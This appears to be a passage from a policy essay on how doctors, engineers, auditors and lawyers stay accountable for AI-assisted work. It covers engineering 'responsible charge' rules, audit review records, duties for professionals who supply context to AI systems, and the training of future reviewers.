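These reactions give radiologists a reason to agree with an AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 10 of those patients have a bleed. A radiologist who orders more tests for all 100 can't miss a bleed that the AI found, but 90 patients will have tests they didn't need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone bears the cost. A real jury would hear experts and discuss the case, so it could decide differently from people reading a short description. But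 a radiologist's behaviour depends on the verdict she fears, even if it is unlikely.

### Engineers must direct what they seal

American engineers certify designs by sealing them, and they may seal only work of which they were in "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being actively engaged in the work "from conception to completion". An engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has finished them doesn't meet the definition.

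NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the definition to a hypothetical environmental engineer whose mentor has retired, leaving no one to check her work. She uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for changing groundwater infrastructure. She checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. Her client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

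NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer could use AI for both the report and the plans, but that her experience did not excuse how she had used it. It found that she had acted unethically by sealing plans over which she had not kept responsible charge. It also criticised her for putting the client's information into an open tool without permission when preparing the report, which it compared to making the information public, and for leaving out technical citations.

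To stay in responsible charge of an AI-made design, an engineer has to set the constraints, challenge the AI's proposals and understand the result, much as they would with an intern. The board had taken a similar view of earlier technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal computer-aided designs made under their direction. In 1998 it condemned an engineer who bought a design program on CD-ROM and began offering services in a field where they had no experience.

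The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an engineer who uses AI must be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. How much this demands depends on what "reproduce" means. If an AI compares 10,000 layouts for a steel frame and picks the lightest, an engineer can use ordinary software to confirm that the chosen frame will carry its loads, but she can't repeat the whole search. Requiring the confirmation protects the public, but requiring the search would rule out safe designs just because a person couldn't have found them.

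Many of these standards are not binding law. NCEES, the council of American licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, adopted a position statement in 2025 that calls for independent checks of AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but told them that Idaho had not made it a law or rule.

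In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador's engineering regulator, PEGNL, gives more detailed guidance. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) says engineers should test a tool on problems with known answers and record its version, its role in the work and the checks they made. If they can't inspect how it works, as with most language models, they have to review its output independently. They can't blame the software in a disciplinary hearing, and ignoring the guideline could itself lead to discipline.

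### When the preparer is an AI

Auditors usually split work between a preparer and a reviewer. A junior might match a company's invoices to its payments, and a manager would then ask how she did it and why she accepted any unusual ones. Ng and Ng, a retired chief executive and his son writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, point out that replacing the junior with an AI leaves only one accountable person. The manager can ask the AI to explain its work, but the explanation may be plausible without accurately describing what it did.

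This is a good argument against relying on the AI's explanations, but a firm can also have its software log every file the AI opened and every calculation it ran. Such a log could be more complete than a junior's memory. The manager would still have to judge whether the AI had chosen the right evidence, and would have no one else to share the blame with.

Existing audit rules assume that people do the work. The standards of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, require records from which an experienced outsider can determine who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. If an AI tests 10,000 invoices, a firm might formally comply by naming the employee who started the program, but an investigator would learn very little from that about who had exercised judgement.

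Most software engineers have no licence. NCEES stopped offering its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it. Employers and individual projects therefore set their own sign-off rules. By 2026, the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had barred AI agents from adding the "signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. A separate line credits the AI's help.

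Someone who breaks this rule may have her code rejected, but no regulator can stop her from writing software elsewhere. In a position statement, NSPE proposes holding people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the standards of licensed engineers. That would help most when the main errors are in the system's design, which a doctor or official who uses it can't change.

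### How the rules compare

The professions agree on the basic duties but differ in how they apply them:

| Duty | Doctors | Lawyers | Engineers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can justify following or rejecting the AI | Understand the tool's abilities and limits | Competent in the field before using AI | Have the skill the audit task needs |
| Verification | Apply clinical judgement to the output | Depends on the tool and task, but includes checking citations | Check independently, and in North Carolina be able to reproduce the output | Gather enough evidence for each conclusion |
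| Disclosure | Varies by state and use | If the client asks, or if AI informs an important decision | NSPE encourages it, and PEGNL requires it when AI materially affects the work | No general duty to mention AI in the audit report |
| Supervision | Oversee the AI as a tool | Supervise it as nonlawyer assistance | Direct the work throughout | Review the preparer's work |
| Records | Reasons for departing from the AI's advice | No general duty to log AI use | Inputs, tools and checks | Who did the work, who reviewed it and the evidence |

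All of this assumes decision support. A doctor can't give her reasons for following advice she never saw, and an engineer can't direct a design that an AI finishes and sends to the builder. In the later stages of Utah's pilots, a doctor's name may be on a prescription that no doctor has read. An engineer who sealed a design she hadn't read would break the rule on responsible charge.

A profession could keep certain decisions for people, as the ABA does for legal advice. Otherwise it has to define duties that someone can carry out without seeing each case, such as testing the system, approving its protocol and stopping it when it fails. Engineers Europe has done part of this by matching the checks to the risk. AI that tidies up a text needs a basic review, while AI that influences a safety-critical design needs formal verification and an independent review. But even these checks assume that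 an engineer approves the result.

### Duties for people who supply context

A professional in the context role approves nothing, so rules about signatures don't cover her. Four duties would suit the role. Parts of them already exist, but applying them to someone who only informs an AI's decision is still a proposal:

| Duty | Nearest existing rule | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate and complete context | North Carolina's guidelines tell engineers to give AI only data they have verified as accurate and complete | Covering facts that any professional gives to a system that decides |
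| Record it | North Carolina and PEGNL expect records of AI inputs or sources, and doctors must keep accurate notes | Recording the system's question next to the answer |
| Answer the system's questions | General duties to be diligent and to share relevant information with colleagues | Treating a system's question like one from a colleague |
| Refuse a role without enough time or authority | NSPE's code tells engineers to withdraw if a client insists on substandard plans, and the ABA tells lawyers to control their workload | Covering people who sign nothing |

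A duty to give the system "complete" information would be fairer if it covered only facts that a professional knows, or should know, and should recognise as important to the decision. A doctor would have to mention the patient's limp even if the system required only the kidney test result. She wouldn't have to report everything she knows about a patient she has treated for years, because she would never finish and most of it wouldn't change the prescription.

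Confidentiality also limits the duty. NSPE faulted the environmental engineer for giving an AI too much of her client's information, and a lawyer may need a client's consent before sharing any client information with an AI. A professional who has to leave out an important fact should tell the system, or the person responsible for it, that something is missing. Otherwise the system may treat the omission as a sign that there is no problem.

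The record should keep what she observed separate from what she inferred. "He was limping on Tuesday" is an observation, while "he is probably taking painkillers" is a guess that the system should check. She should also be able to answer "I don't know", because a form that accepts only yes or no could record a false statement under her name when she is unsure.

The duty to answer depends on having time to do so. Suppose a system sends a pharmacist 60 questions in a shift, and each takes three minutes to look up properly. She needs three hours, so if her employer allows one, she can answer only 20 with care. She should tell her employer and leave the other 40 unanswered instead of guessing, and the system should hold those decisions until it has an answer.

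### Is this fair to the individual?

One objection is that employers create most of these problems. A clinic buys the software, sets the workload and decides whether the screen has a comment box. Giving the doctor more duties could simply make her a moral crumple zone, a more convenient person to blame. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which 41% of European respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

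The best reply is that a professional duty gives an employee grounds to refuse. An employer can find someone more willing if one pharmacist objects to the 60 questions as a matter of preference, but if every pharmacist would risk her licence by guessing, the employer has to provide more time or send fewer questions. A written record also helps a pharmacist show later that she asked for more time.

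This works only if regulators enforce the duty consistently and also hold employers accountable. An employee who needs her job may accept an unsafe workload despite the rule, and disciplining her won't reduce the workload for her replacement. Regulators should first ask whether she had the time, information and authority to do what the rule required.

Some rules already cover organisations. The ABA makes law firm partners responsible for having measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. It also protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable ethical question, but not one who obeys a clearly improper order. PEGNL regulates engineering firms as well as individuals and requires firms to set internal policies for AI. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) likewise advises engineering firms to manage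 their organisation's capability as well as the technology.

American medical boards mainly license individuals. They can discipline the doctor who signs the overnight list, but they usually have much less power over the company that gave her ten minutes to do it. New duties for individuals are therefore harder to justify in medicine than in engineering, unless regulators impose matching duties on clinics and insurers.

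### Who will train the next reviewers?

Professionals learn to judge work by doing it, and AI now does much of the simple work that juniors used to practise on. In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at KPMG in India calls this a paradox, because experienced people must oversee AI, but AI removes the jobs where they gained that experience. The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy study may have lost some of their skill after working with AI, and a junior who always works with it may never acquire that skill.

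Some experimental evidence supports this. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. Among the AI users, people who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who only had the AI write code. The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

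An employer may not notice the loss for years. Suppose a firm needs ten senior reviewers who each stay for 20 years, so it has to replace one every two years. If training takes eight years and half the trainees leave, it must hire one junior a year. When it stops hiring, it saves a salary immediately, and its existing trainees can fill the vacancies for almost eight years. After that it can recruit from its competitors, unless they have also stopped hiring juniors. Since each firm gains by letting the others do the training, a licensing body may have to require firms to train juniors.

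The KPMG partner recommends moving juniors through hands-on work, having them review cases alongside an AI, and letting them practise on old cases with planted errors. These exercises would work best if juniors reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. But someone has to pay for them. Clients used to pay for much of juniors' training without noticing, because juniors learned by doing work the clients needed. Once an AI can do that work, clients may refuse to pay a person to do it more slowly.

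Licensing rules give the professions some control over this. The model rules for engineers in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) require experience that shows increasing quality and responsibility, normally under a licensed engineer. One motion would also accept "mentorship" for applicants whose employers have no licensed engineer to supervise them. That could help a junior in a small firm, but a mentor outside the firm may never see how much of her work an AI did. A licensing board could ask applicants to show which designs they produced themselves and which they only reviewed, and require enough of their own work to show they can recognise a bad design.
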